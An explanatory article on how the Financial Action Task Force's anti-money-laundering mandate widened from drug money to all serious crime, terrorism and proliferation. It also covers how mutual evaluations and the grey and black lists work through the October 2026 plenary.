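# How the Financial Action Task Force's mandate grew from drug money to terrorism, proliferation and tax

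## What the Financial Action Task Force is and how money-laundering rules work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its standards, the forty FATF Recommendations, describe the laws a country should pass, the duties it should place on banks and some other businesses, and the help it should give foreign investigators. More than 200 jurisdictions, which include territories such as Hong Kong (which has its own FATF seat) as well as countries, have committed to the standards, according to *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence and security institute.

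Governments designed money-laundering rules to deal with drug money and have since extended them to terrorism, proliferation and tax crimes. They could do this without a treaty because of how the FATF makes decisions and what banks must do when a payment looks suspicious.

### Members, plenary and secretariat

The FATF's members are 38 countries and territories and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. The countries include the United States, China, India and most of the major financial centres. Russia is still on the list of members that accompanies the FATF's *Ministerial Declarations*, but with a note that its membership has been suspended since 24 February 2023.

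Most other countries take part through nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF, such as Moneyval in the Council of Europe and the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering. Under the FATF's *Mandate* (2019), which sets out its aims and organisation, these bodies endorse the Recommendations and review their own members by the FATF's method. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries and give them technical help. Observers include Interpol and the Egmont Group, an association of the national agencies that receive banks' reports.

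Every member sits in the plenary, the FATF's main decision-making body, which adopts and amends the standards, approves reports, admits members and appoints the president. It works by consensus and meets at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. The president serves for two years, and Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom chaired his first plenary in October 2026. Ministers of the member countries meet every two years to set the general direction. The secretariat sits in Paris at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD provides the secretariat's services, but the FATF's president instructs the staff and the FATF's members pay for them.

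The FATF is not based on a treaty. Its founding act is a very short paragraph in the economic declaration of the G7's Paris summit, as the legal scholar Sara De Vido (2015) notes in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*. By its own terms, the present mandate is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The ministers' declarations are not binding either. The Council of the European Union, in *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026), authorised the European Commission to sign the latest one as a "non-binding instrument". The FATF therefore cannot legislate, fine a bank or prosecute anyone. A bank's duties come from national law, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out for American banks in particular.

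De Vido nevertheless argues that the FATF resembles an international organisation in most important respects. It works as a permanent body, it has a compliance system that changes its members' laws, and it drafts its own mandate, which ministers then endorse. When she wrote, ministers had never rejected a document the FATF had adopted. She calls such bodies "soft organizations" and notes that no international court had yet considered who would be responsible if one of them committed a wrongful act.

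Under its mandate, the FATF aims to "protect financial systems and the broader economy from threats of money laundering", and from the financing of terrorism and proliferation (the spread of weapons of mass destruction). The mandate lists ten tasks, including studying criminals' methods, writing the standards, reviewing members and dealing with countries that fall short. The FATF may respond to new threats to the financial system, whether the UN Security Council, the G20 or the FATF itself identifies them. Members may also agree on new tasks for the FATF, but "only where it has a particular additional contribution to make" and without duplicating work done elsewhere. Adding a new purpose therefore requires agreement among the members, but not ratification by any parliament.

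### Money laundering as a derivative crime

Laundering money means disguising its criminal origin so that somebody can use it safely. It can happen only where an earlier crime, called the predicate offence, produced the money. A restaurant owner who deposits 9,000 dollars in cash at the bank every Monday does nothing wrong if the money came from diners. If it came from heroin sales and the owner knows it, the same deposit is laundering, even though the banknotes and the paying-in slip look no different.

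Anti-money-laundering rules rely on bank clerks noticing when a customer's money does not fit what the bank knows about them. Clerks can rarely see the predicate offence, which is the crime that produced the money.

### One payment, from the bank to the court

Suppose a man opens an account for a company that imports used cars. The bank's know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires it to identify him, verify his identity and keep records. The bank must also find out who ultimately owns the company. It uses his answers about the business to draw up a risk profile, which might lead it to expect ten transfers a month from dealers in two neighbouring countries.

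The bank then monitors the account. In the seventh month, $190,000 arrives from a consultancy with no visible connection to cars, and the next morning nearly all of it leaves for a third country. The bank's software compares the transfer with the customer's profile and raises an alert. An employee reads the account's history, perhaps asks the customer for an invoice, and decides whether there is an ordinary explanation. Often there is one, such as the importer having sold his premises.

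If the bank still suspects that the funds are criminal, it files a confidential suspicious transaction report with the state. It does not have to prove that a crime took place or know which crime it might be. It must not warn the customer ("tipping off"), because that would give him time to move the money.

The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that receives such reports and passes them to investigators. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. Its analysts can compare the bank's report with other banks' reports about the consultancy and ask a counterpart abroad for information. So far everyone has acted on suspicion, but investigators now need to show that the money came from a crime, such as a fraud on pensioners in another country. The bank records they need may be held abroad. If they succeed, a court can convict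 the importer of laundering and confiscate the money, provided that someone froze it before it disappeared.

That proviso matters because stolen money can move quickly. In Thailand, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, it could leave a victim's account and exit the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realise what had happened. Thomson gave both figures at a press conference after the October 2026 plenary. The file that results from a bank employee reading an alert will therefore often concern money that has already gone.

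Private companies do the first half of this work at their own expense, and they check all their customers. The state then receives reports on people who seemed odd to someone at a bank, including some who have done nothing wrong. Both things are true whatever the predicate offence (the crime that produced the money).

### How the list of predicate offences sets the system's reach

The FATF lists crime types, called designated categories of offences, that every country must treat as predicate offences. Countries may add others, and some count every crime as a predicate offence.

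If illegal logging is not a predicate offence in a country, the profits from it are not criminal proceeds under that country's laundering law. A bank that suspects a timber exporter of felling trees without permits has nothing to report on that ground alone, so the financial intelligence unit does not hear about it. Prosecutors can pursue the loggers under forestry law, but they cannot charge the accountant who moved the profits with laundering. A foreign state asked for account records may reply that it sees no laundering case to help with.

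Now the legislature adds illegal logging to the list of predicate offences. The bank has to learn what payments for illegal timber look like, watch for them and report them. The accountant risks prosecution. The request for records now meets a common condition for legal assistance, that both states recognise the offence. The change requires no new agency or form, and the bank's customers answer much the same questions as before.

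A small change to the list can therefore extend the system. In October 2021 the plenary revised the glossary definition of the designated categories to clarify which offences fall under environmental crime, according to the log of amendments that the FATF (2012) keeps with the Recommendations. The practical effect varies by country. Where every crime is already a predicate, a new entry matters only if the conduct was not previously a crime.

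### Mutual evaluation and the risk-based approach

The FATF cannot compel a country to change its law, so it reviews countries and publishes the results. In these reviews, called mutual evaluations, experts from other jurisdictions assess a country's laws and their results against the Recommendations. The plenary then discusses and adopts the report. A new round is under way. The FATF (2025) announced the first two reports in October 2025, and it adopted the evaluations of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026. Each country in this round also receives a roadmap of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026).

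Assessors rate a country's technical compliance and its effectiveness separately. Technical compliance is how fully the country's laws and rules meet each Recommendation. In June 2026, for example, Regulation Asia's *Financial Action Task Force* page reported that Indonesia had risen to "Compliant" on a key Recommendation after amending its rules on terrorist-financing sanctions. Effectiveness is what those laws and rules achieve in practice, and a country can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

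Australia may soon be an example of this. Its parliament passed a wide-ranging reform in November 2024, which closed several gaps that assessors had found in 2015. But transitional rules let businesses keep using the old identification procedures for initial customer checks until 31 March 2029. Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026), a commentary, therefore predicts that the current evaluation will find little change in daily practice.

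The gap is widest in poor countries. Thomson said that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes across the world's least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness. These ratings measure how well institutions meet the FATF's goals, not how much dirty money passes through a country. Even so, a rate that high suggests that many governments adopt the standards without the means to carry them out. According to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026), the October 2026 plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries so that they can begin with the reforms that matter most.

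The risk-based approach is meant to keep the burden proportionate by making controls stricter where risk is higher and lighter where it is lower. A retired teacher who receives one pension payment a month needs less scrutiny than a company with hidden owners and accounts in four countries. Even a customer's connection with a country on the FATF's public grey list, which names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, does not by itself oblige an American bank to apply extra checks, as the National Law Review article explains.

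When the FATF announced its *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), it called this approach "the cornerstone of the FATF Standards". But it has had to correct how the approach is applied. In February 2025 the plenary amended the Recommendations so that countries must allow and encourage simplified measures in lower-risk areas, where previously they had more freedom to insist on the full procedure. Banks have their own reason to be cautious, because a regulator may punish them for missing a launderer, but if they turn away a harmless customer they usually lose only that customer's business.

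### More crimes, more businesses, more countries

Governments can extend the system by adding crimes, as in the logging example. They can also add purposes that do not depend on an earlier crime. Terrorist financing is the main case. The money may be lawful, such as a salary or a charitable gift, and the offence lies in where it is going. Banks must therefore ask what a customer intends to do with money as well as where it came from, and intentions are harder to judge from an account.

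Governments can also place the duties on more kinds of business. In October 2018 the FATF amended its Recommendations to cover virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and the companies that exchange or transfer them. It added detailed rules in June 2019. The Australian reform extended the national regime to estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, conveyancers and accountants. None of these changes required a new crime. A lawyer who previously only had to avoid taking part in laundering now has to check clients and report suspicions about them.

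The number of countries involved has grown partly because the FATF has added members. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which were still joining in April 2019, are now full members. Far more of the growth has come through the regional bodies, whose members accept the Recommendations and undergo evaluation, though most have no seat of their own in the FATF's plenary.

Each kind of growth increases the effect of the others. In 2021, when the plenary clarified what counts as environmental crime, the change affected not only banks but also cryptocurrency exchanges, which the FATF had brought under its standards three years earlier. It also affected well over a hundred countries that are not FATF members.

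## 1989 to 2003: from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crime

The leaders of the G7 met in Paris in July 1989 mainly to discuss growth, trade, debt and the environment. Two of the 56 numbered paragraphs in the G7's *Economic Declaration* (1989) concern drugs. The leaders wrote that the drug problem "has reached devastating proportions", and they urged other countries to help fight both trafficking and "the laundering of its proceeds". They named no other source of laundered money. The declaration also mentions insider trading, but in a paragraph on financial markets that calls for more international cooperation on regulation.

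Among other measures, they agreed to convene a task force from the summit countries and others with an interest. According to the FATF (1990), its mandate was to assess what governments had already done to stop launderers from using banks, and to consider further steps, including legal changes that would help countries assist each other's courts. This wording covers money laundering in general. The restriction to drugs came from the surrounding passage and from the worldwide alarm over narcotics, which the FATF (1990) gives as the background to the task force's creation.

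Eight countries joined the original seven. Hansard (1990), the British Parliament's record of proceedings, lists them as Austria, Australia, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Luxembourg and Switzerland, both known for strict bank secrecy, therefore helped write the standards from the start.

### The Vienna Convention's definition of laundering

The task force could use an existing definition of money laundering from the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, usually called the Vienna Convention, which governments had agreed in 1988. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, the convention requires the states that join it to make drug-related laundering a crime and to pass laws on confiscating assets.

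Many countries copied their laundering offence from the Vienna Convention or from a Council of Europe treaty of 1990 with similar wording. In a review of its members' laws between 1992 and 1999, the FATF divided the conduct that the two treaties describe into three kinds:

- converting or transferring property in order to hide its illicit origin, or to help somebody escape the legal consequences of their actions
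- concealing or disguising the property's true nature, source, location, movement or ownership
- acquiring, possessing or using the property while knowing, at the time of receiving it, that it was the proceeds of crime

A prosecutor must also prove what the accused knew. Under the Vienna Convention, a court may infer that knowledge from the facts, so a confession is not necessary. For example, a court might infer it if a man accepted a suitcase of banknotes from a stranger every week and paid them into eleven accounts.

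None of these acts is specific to drugs. People conceal who owns a house in much the same way whether the money for it came from heroin or forged invoices. Only the words describing where the property came from limited the offence to drugs, so a legislature could change those words and leave the rest of the offence alone.

### The Recommendations of 1990

The task force completed its report on 6 February 1990, less than seven months after the summit. The report ended with forty Recommendations, which had no formal legal status, as the British government told Parliament that April. Several left governments a choice, and later revisions removed some of those choices.

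In the first version of the FATF standards, Recommendation 4 asked each country to make the laundering of drug money a crime, as the Vienna Convention already required. Recommendation 5 asked countries to consider extending the offence to the proceeds of all serious crimes. This extension was optional, so a country that considered including crimes such as fraud and extortion but legislated only on drug money still complied. Governments kept tax offences out of the project at this stage.

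Under Recommendation 16, governments could either permit or require banks to report suspicions that a customer's money was criminal. Permission alone was a large change in some countries, where a bank employee who told the police about a customer's account could be breaking the law.

Recommendation 24 asked countries to consider a much broader kind of reporting. Banks would tell a central agency about every currency transaction above a fixed amount, whether or not it looked suspicious, and the agency would keep the reports in a computer database. The database would include a farmer who sold a tractor for cash as well as a drug dealer, and lawful transactions would usually outnumber criminal ones. The FATF made "strict safeguards" to ensure proper use of the information a condition of such a system, but did not specify what they should be.

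### What members did before the rules changed

Two years later, few governments had done much more than the minimum, and many had done less. According to the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992), only a slight majority of members had a specific law against laundering drug money, and very few had extended the offence beyond drugs. Ten had ratified the Vienna Convention. About a quarter of members required financial institutions to report suspicions, while some prohibited it. In about half, a bank that reported a suspicion could still warn the customer.

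The FATF's first mutual evaluations show how much early national laws differed. France required all financial and non-financial professions to report suspicious transactions, which went beyond the Recommendations, but its laundering offence covered only drug money, so prosecutors could not bring a laundering case over a reported deposit that came from another crime. Sweden had a law against laundering the proceeds of any illicit activity, but its banks did not yet have to report, so prosecutors might never hear about a suspicious deposit.

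The evaluators suggested that the French system "might gain in efficiency" if the offence covered all serious crimes. France already met the 1990 standard on this point, so they were in effect recommending the optional part of it. They had practical reasons, since bank employees seldom know which crime produced the money in an unusual payment, and the FATF's annual report described differences between national predicate offences as a potential obstacle to cooperation.

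In several countries, including Australia, Finland and Portugal, prosecutors had to prove the specific crime that had produced the money. If police find $400,000 in the storage unit of a gang that both sells cocaine and extorts money from shopkeepers, the person hiding the cash may go free under a law confined to drugs, because nobody can show which crime the money came from. The FATF later observed that a short list of predicate offences made this problem worse.

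Most members widened the offence before the FATF required them to. Its review of the 1990s counts how many of the 26 member governments had each kind of law:

| Year | Laundering of drug money is a crime | Laundering the proceeds of other serious crimes is also covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15 | 10 |
| 1994 | 23 | 16 |
| 1995 | 24 | 19 |
| 1996 | 25 | 19 |
| 1997 | 26 | 23 |
| 1998 | 26 | 24 |
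| 1999 | 26 | 24 |

These figures rest partly on governments' reports about themselves, but the order of events is fairly clear. Nineteen members had extended their money laundering laws beyond drug proceeds by 1996, the year the FATF made this compulsory.

Rules on reporting suspicions of money laundering also spread among FATF members. By 1994 every member allowed its banks to report suspicions and nineteen jurisdictions required it, according to the FATF (1994). European law probably explains much of the increase. Eighteen members belonged to the European Community or the wider European Economic Area, and they had to comply with a directive on money laundering before 1 January 1993. The FATF expected the directive to make reporting compulsory in Sweden.

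### The revision of 1996

In 1992 the FATF decided to add no new Recommendations for the time being because it wanted members to carry out the existing ones. It issued explanatory notes instead. By early 1996 it was conducting a full review. In March of that year Bruce Zagaris (1996) wrote in a law journal article, *FATF Review of 40 Recommendations Will Extend Predicate Offenses*, that the predicate offences would probably come to include any serious crime. In June the FATF adopted the revised text, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996).

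It had made changes on nine points. FinCEN's *FATF Updates Anti Money Laundering Standards*, a summary by the American financial intelligence unit, picks out five:

- the extension of predicate offences to serious crimes beyond drug trafficking
- compulsory reporting of suspicious transactions
- the inclusion of non-financial businesses
- attention to new payment technologies
- support for investigative techniques that follow the money from the street dealer to the head of the organisation

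The FATF called the change to predicate offences the "most critical". It reported that in some countries crimes other than drug trafficking were the main source of laundered money. A law confined to drugs would miss most of the laundering in those countries. The change also widened the Recommendations on confiscation, bank records and extradition, because they all depend on what counts as laundering.

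The new Recommendation 4 absorbed the old Recommendation 5, so the later ones moved up by one number. The FATF had previously asked countries to consider other serious crimes. It now told them to extend the drug offence to "one based on serious offences", but left each country to decide which serious crimes to include.

The FATF also removed governments' choice between permitting and requiring banks to report suspicions. Banks that suspect criminal funds "should be required to report promptly". The text protects employees who report in good faith from being sued or prosecuted, even if they did not know what the underlying crime was, and even if there was none. It also says banks should not warn the customer. These protections make sense for people who have to act on suspicion, but they also mean that a customer who has done nothing wrong may never find out about the report, and usually cannot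 sue over it if he does.

Other parts of the revision were weaker than FinCEN's summary suggests. The FATF asked authorities only to "consider" applying the rules to non-financial businesses, and only when those businesses carried out financial activities such as lending or changing money. The provision could cover a jeweller who also ran a currency exchange, but not one who only sold rings, even for cash.

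The FATF kept its proposal for a database of large currency transactions optional and retained the reference to strict safeguards. The authorities were to have access to the data "for use in money laundering cases". In a country whose laundering law had covered only drug money, complying with the new Recommendation 4 extended that phrase to cases involving fraud or extortion.

### How countries chose their predicate offences

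By 1998 every member except Japan and Singapore had extended the laundering offence beyond drugs, and those two passed the necessary laws in the second half of 1999. Turkey, the last member without any offence of laundering drug money, had created one by 1997. The wider offence also became a condition of joining the FATF. According to The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, candidates had to have already made it a crime to launder the proceeds of drug trafficking "and other serious crimes". Argentina, Brazil and Mexico joined in June 2000, after the FATF assessed them.

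Each country could decide which crimes were serious, so members' laws differed. The FATF's review sorts them into three groups. Australia, Finland, Italy and the United Kingdom counted all crimes, or all those that a higher court could try. Austria, New Zealand and Switzerland counted crimes that the law punished with more than a certain number of years in prison. Canada listed 45 crimes, Greece 20 and the United States more than 130.

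An example shows how much the method can matter. A warehouse worker steals phones worth $30,000 and sells them. His cousin knows where the cash came from and pays it into the account of her nail salon, a little at a time, as if customers had spent it there. Assume that theft carries a maximum sentence of two years in every country. (Real penalties vary, but holding them constant makes the effect of the method visible.) Under the rules that the FATF recorded in the 1990s, the results would be as follows:

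| Method | Country | Which crimes count | Is this theft a predicate offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | Italy | All crimes, or all that a higher court can try | Yes, if a higher court can try it |
| Penalty threshold | Switzerland | Crimes punishable by more than one year | Yes |
| Penalty threshold | Austria | Crimes punishable by more than three years | No |
| Penalty threshold | New Zealand | Crimes punishable by more than five years | No |
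| List | Greece | Twenty named crimes | Only if the list includes theft |

The cousin does the same thing in each country, but she could face a money laundering charge in Switzerland and not in Austria, although she might be guilty of some other offence there. The threshold is based on the maximum penalty in the law, not the sentence a judge would pass, so the theft would still be a predicate offence in Switzerland even if the warehouse worker only got a fine.

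If the worker stole the phones in one country and his cousin banked the money in another, her country must also decide whether a foreign theft counts. Hong Kong's test was whether the conduct would have been a serious enough crime had it happened in Hong Kong. Swiss law required that it be punishable where it took place. The United States had by far the longest list of domestic predicate offences among these examples but, according to the FATF, a "very limited list" of foreign ones. An American prosecutor could therefore have a laundering case for a theft in Ohio but not for the same theft in Ontario.

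The FATF thought these differences mattered less than they might seem to, since most members covered a broadly similar range of serious crimes. Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland had also made an early exception to the principle that laundering requires criminal proceeds. They made it a crime to launder money for a criminal organisation, without relying on a predicate offence. A prosecutor usually had to show only that the property belonged to a member of the organisation, even if it came from a legal business.

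### The list of 2003

In 2003 the FATF revised the standards again and set a common minimum. Its new first Recommendation drew on the Vienna Convention and the Palermo Convention, a United Nations treaty of 2000 against transnational organised crime. *The 40 Recommendations* now called on countries to apply the laundering offence to all serious offences, so as to include "the widest range of predicate offences".

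Governments could still use any of the three methods. A country with a penalty threshold could include every crime that its own law classed as a serious offence, or every crime with a maximum penalty of more than one year in prison. Countries whose legal systems also set minimum penalties could include crimes with a minimum of more than six months.

Whichever method it chose, a country had to include a range of offences within each designated category. The categories include drug trafficking, fraud, corruption, robbery or theft, environmental crime and insider trading. Insider trading, which the G7 had discussed in 1989 as a matter for market regulators, therefore came under the same laundering rules as drug trafficking.

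For the stolen phones, this list matters more than the penalty threshold. Without the list, Austria's three-year rule might have survived if Austrian law treated only crimes above that level as serious. But theft is a designated category, and the standard requires a range of offences in each category. Every country must therefore make at least some thefts predicate offences, though it may leave out the most trivial ones.

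The FATF also said that predicate offences should extend to conduct in another country if it is a crime there and would have been a predicate offence at home. For example, the rule would cover someone who launders money from phones stolen abroad, as long as the theft was a crime where it happened and would have been a predicate offence in the launderer's own country.

The three methods also differ in how new predicate offences are added over time. Suppose a parliament raises the maximum penalty for driving an unlicensed taxi from six months to two years because of complaints about unsafe cars. In a country with a one-year threshold, the fares immediately become the proceeds of a predicate offence, even if nobody mentioned money laundering in the debate. A bank that suspects where the driver's deposits come from then has to report them. Where all crimes count, any profitable activity that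 parliament bans becomes a predicate offence on the day the ban takes effect. A country with a list has to decide separately whether to add it. Lists are slower to expand and leave gaps, but somebody has to propose and defend each addition.

### Drift or decision

These fourteen years can be seen as drift, in which nobody chose the final result. The G7 leaders wanted to deal with a drug emergency, and they do not seem to have imagined a system that would cover stolen phones. On this view, once banks had compliance departments and governments had agencies to read their reports, adding another crime took little extra work, so officials kept adding more.

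The record fits this account only in part. The FATF included the wider offence as an option in its first Recommendations, and evaluators encouraged France to use it in 1992. The FATF made it compulsory after a review whose likely outcome was known in advance, and by then most members had adopted it. The 2003 list dealt with a problem the FATF had identified eleven years earlier, when it noted that differences between predicate offences could prevent countries from helping each other. Governments decided on each of these steps and gave reasons for them.

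It is easy to accept their arguments that a bank clerk cannot tell drug money from the proceeds of fraud, and that a court may be unable to help with a crime its own law does not recognise. Their claim that other crimes produced most of the laundered money in some countries is harder to check. The FATF's own review found that many members had neither precise nor up-to-date statistics on many aspects of money laundering, including prosecutions.

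There was even less evidence that wider laws led to better results. Belgium, which had better figures than most, sent 1,863 cases to prosecutors between 1994 and 1999, which led to 273 prosecutions and 182 convictions. The United States convicted far more launderers than any other member, but the FATF thought this might be due to heavy penalties, investigative powers and law enforcement resources. It found the data too poor to say which kinds of law worked best, and noted that there were still very few laundering prosecutions compared with the number of crimes that produced the money. Governments widened the offence because of where they believed the money came from and because the narrower version was awkward to use, without having shown that the original system was succeeding against drug money.

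The mutual evaluations also created pressure to go further than the agreed text. The 1996 standard required countries to punish people who knew they were laundering money, but many evaluators thought this made prosecutors prove too much. Some countries had already extended the offence to people who merely suspected they were laundering money or who were negligent, and the FATF wrote in its review that an easier burden of proof seemed desirable. The evaluators were specialists in financial crime who compared each other's laws and looked for gaps, and a gap was nearly always a reason for a broader law. They did mark members down for lacking privacy safeguards when exchanging information about suspicious transactions, which reduced the number in full compliance. But they had no comparable reason to ask whether a country's list of predicate offences was too long.

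Drift better describes what happened to the limits on the system. Governments debated the crimes they added in 1996, while the safeguards for the currency database stayed as general as they had been in 1990. The FATF still asked only for "proper use of the information", and the range of proper uses had grown with the definition of money laundering.

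## Since 2000: public lists of countries that fall short

The FATF could review its own members from the start, but it had little influence over non-members. It first addressed this in 1990 with Recommendation 21, under which banks were to take special care with customers from countries that lacked anti-money-laundering rules or barely applied them. The recommendation named no countries, so a bank in Brussels had to judge for itself whether a company registered on a Pacific island was a problem, and another bank might accept the same company without question.

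In 2000 the FATF began to publish a list of countries whose controls against money laundering it judged inadequate. It could not order anyone to act on the list, but several of the listed governments changed their banking laws within a year.

### The list of 2000

The FATF called the project the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories initiative. It aimed to have all financial centres adopt measures to prevent, detect and punish money laundering, according to the FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*. Four regional groups reviewed the candidates against 25 criteria. Some concerned banking rules, such as whether customers could open anonymous accounts. Others covered company laws that hid owners, refusals to help foreign investigators, and understaffed agencies.

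In June 2000 the FATF named fifteen jurisdictions: the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, the Cook Islands, Dominica, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Panama, the Philippines, Russia, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. None was then an FATF member. Most were small offshore centres, where a few foreign banks can account for much of the economy.

The fifteen listed countries reacted quickly. In its *Progress Report on Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories* (February 2001), the FATF welcomed "significant additional progress" by most of them, and it took four off the list in June. It also added eight more countries during 2001, including Ukraine, which stayed on the list until February 2004.

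The initiative stalled because the FATF wanted the cooperation of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the G7 recognised the Recommendations as the international standard, and the three bodies began to work out a common method for assessing countries. The Fund and the Bank had far more members than the FATF, including countries on the list. According to an account of the talks published by the IMF, their staff had reservations because the FATF's initiative was involuntary and assessed countries in a different way.

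According to another IMF document, the two institutions' boards conditionally added the Recommendations to their own list of standards in July and August 2002. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2002) reports that one of the IMF's conditions was that the FATF not start another round of listing during a 12-month pilot project. The Board represented the financial industry of one of the fifteen countries, so it had reason to follow the matter closely. That October, the FATF's executive secretary indicated that there would be no new names. The countries still on the list were removed as they changed their laws, with Myanmar the last to leave in October 2006.

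### From a poor evaluation to the grey list

The G20 asked for a new public list in 2009, and the FATF has published its current black and grey lists since 2010. They differ from the old list in two ways that bear on the IMF staff's complaint. The FATF now bases its listings mainly on mutual evaluations, which use the same method for every country in its network. And a country on the grey list has agreed to a plan for getting off it, although a government has little choice about agreeing if the alternative is the black list.

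The process begins when a country's evaluation produces enough low ratings. The country then has an observation period, normally a year, to fix its worst failings before the FATF decides whether to list it. In practice the wait is longer. Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq all joined the grey list in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluations were adopted. The FATF can also take up a country that refuses to take part in the evaluation system, or one that a member nominates.

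The FATF does not put every country with poor ratings through this review. In October 2024 it announced new criteria, which give priority to three groups:

- its own members
- countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, unless they have no more than two banks
- countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion in assets

The FATF will normally leave out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless it believes one poses a significant risk. Even then, that country gets two years of observation instead of one. The FATF drew up these criteria for the new round of evaluations, too late for Laos and Nepal, which are both still classed as least developed and went on the grey list in February 2025.

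If a country does not improve enough during the observation period, the FATF negotiates an action plan with deadlines. The government makes what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to carry it out, and the FATF publishes the country's name with the outstanding items. The FATF's *grey list* (2026), dated 19 June, shows three items left for Kuwait and nine for Bosnia and Herzegovina. Kuwait must persuade estate agents and dealers in precious metals to report suspicions, make sure its register of company owners is accurate, and bring more money-laundering cases over cash carried across its borders.

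These plans also show how the FATF's enforcement has grown along with its mandate. Bolivia must investigate and prosecute more money laundering, including laundering linked to other high-risk crimes "in addition to corruption and drug trafficking". Prosecuting only the laundering of drug money would have met the minimum standard of 1990, but in 2026 it helps to keep a country on a public list. Other plans include items on terrorist financing, sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the supervision of charities. The FATF did not need a new penalty for these subjects, because a failing in any of them can count towards a listing.

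While a country is on the list, the FATF reviews its progress at each plenary, though a country with no immediate deadline may put off reporting. When the plenary decides that the country has "substantially completed" its plan, the FATF sends a team to check that the reforms have begun to work and that the government still supports them. If the team confirms both, the next plenary can remove the country from the list.

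Côte d'Ivoire went through this whole process in two years. The FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, judged its plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026 and removed it on 30 October, allAfrica (2026) reports. Monaco left the list the same day after two years and four months, Bulgaria after three years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after four. The FATF had warned in June that the visit to the Democratic Republic of the Congo would depend on the public health situation, since its team had to be able to travel safely.

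A country can return to the list after being removed. Iraq did so in June 2026, eight years after the FATF had last stopped monitoring it, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. Iraq's new plan includes a legal framework for companies that deal in virtual assets, which the FATF's standards did not cover in detail when Iraq left the list.

### The lists after the October 2026 plenary

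A country that does not carry out its plan can be moved to the black list. The FATF moved Myanmar there in October 2022, when most of the items in its plan were still unfinished a year after the final deadline, according to an FATF statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *North Korea, Iran, and Myanmar Continue to Remain on FATF's Blacklist*. The FATF calls on governments to impose extra checks on black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Those against North Korea include closing any branches of North Korean banks and ending correspondent relationships, through which one bank makes payments abroad for another.

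The October 2026 plenary removed four countries from the grey list and added none. It left the black list unchanged. Taking those four from the 22 names in the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), which dates from June, leaves the following:

| List | Jurisdictions | What the FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, British Virgin Islands, Yemen | To take the FATF's findings into account when judging risk |
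| Black list | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Black list | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks and countermeasures |

The grey list changes quickly. *FATF занесла Алжир, Анголу, Кот-д'Івуар і Ліван до «сірого» списку* (Мінфін, 2024) lists all 24 countries that were on it in October 2024. Two years later, fourteen of them had left, including Croatia, Nigeria and South Africa, and eight others had joined.

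Vietnam is the country most likely to move in the other direction. Its action plan is overdue, and in October the FATF expressed "significant concern" at the pace of Vietnam's work. Unless Vietnam makes tangible improvements by February 2027, the FATF will "consider next steps", the National Law Review reports. The FATF has not said what those steps would be, but Myanmar's case makes blacklisting an obvious possibility.

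It is far from automatic, however. Every deadline in the plans of Cameroon and Haiti had also expired by June 2026, but the FATF only noted their continued progress and encouraged them to finish. The FATF told Myanmar that countermeasures might follow if it made no progress by October 2025. A year after that date, the plenary repeated the warning with a new deadline of February 2027 and put more emphasis on the scam operations in the country.

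### Why banks act on a list that does not bind them

The FATF said in its June 2026 statement that it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country. It added that its standards "do not envisage derisking", which means cutting off whole classes of customers to avoid the risk posed by a few. But in the same passage it encouraged all jurisdictions to use the information on the list in their own risk analysis.

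National regulators then pass the list on. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas tells the firms it supervises to weigh the risks of listed countries even though the FATF has not called for extra checks. India's central bank forwarded the October lists with a reminder that they do not bar legitimate trade, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026). A bank that receives such a notice can still treat a Kenyan customer like any other, but if the customer turns out to be a launderer, the bank will have to explain to the regulator what it did with the notice.

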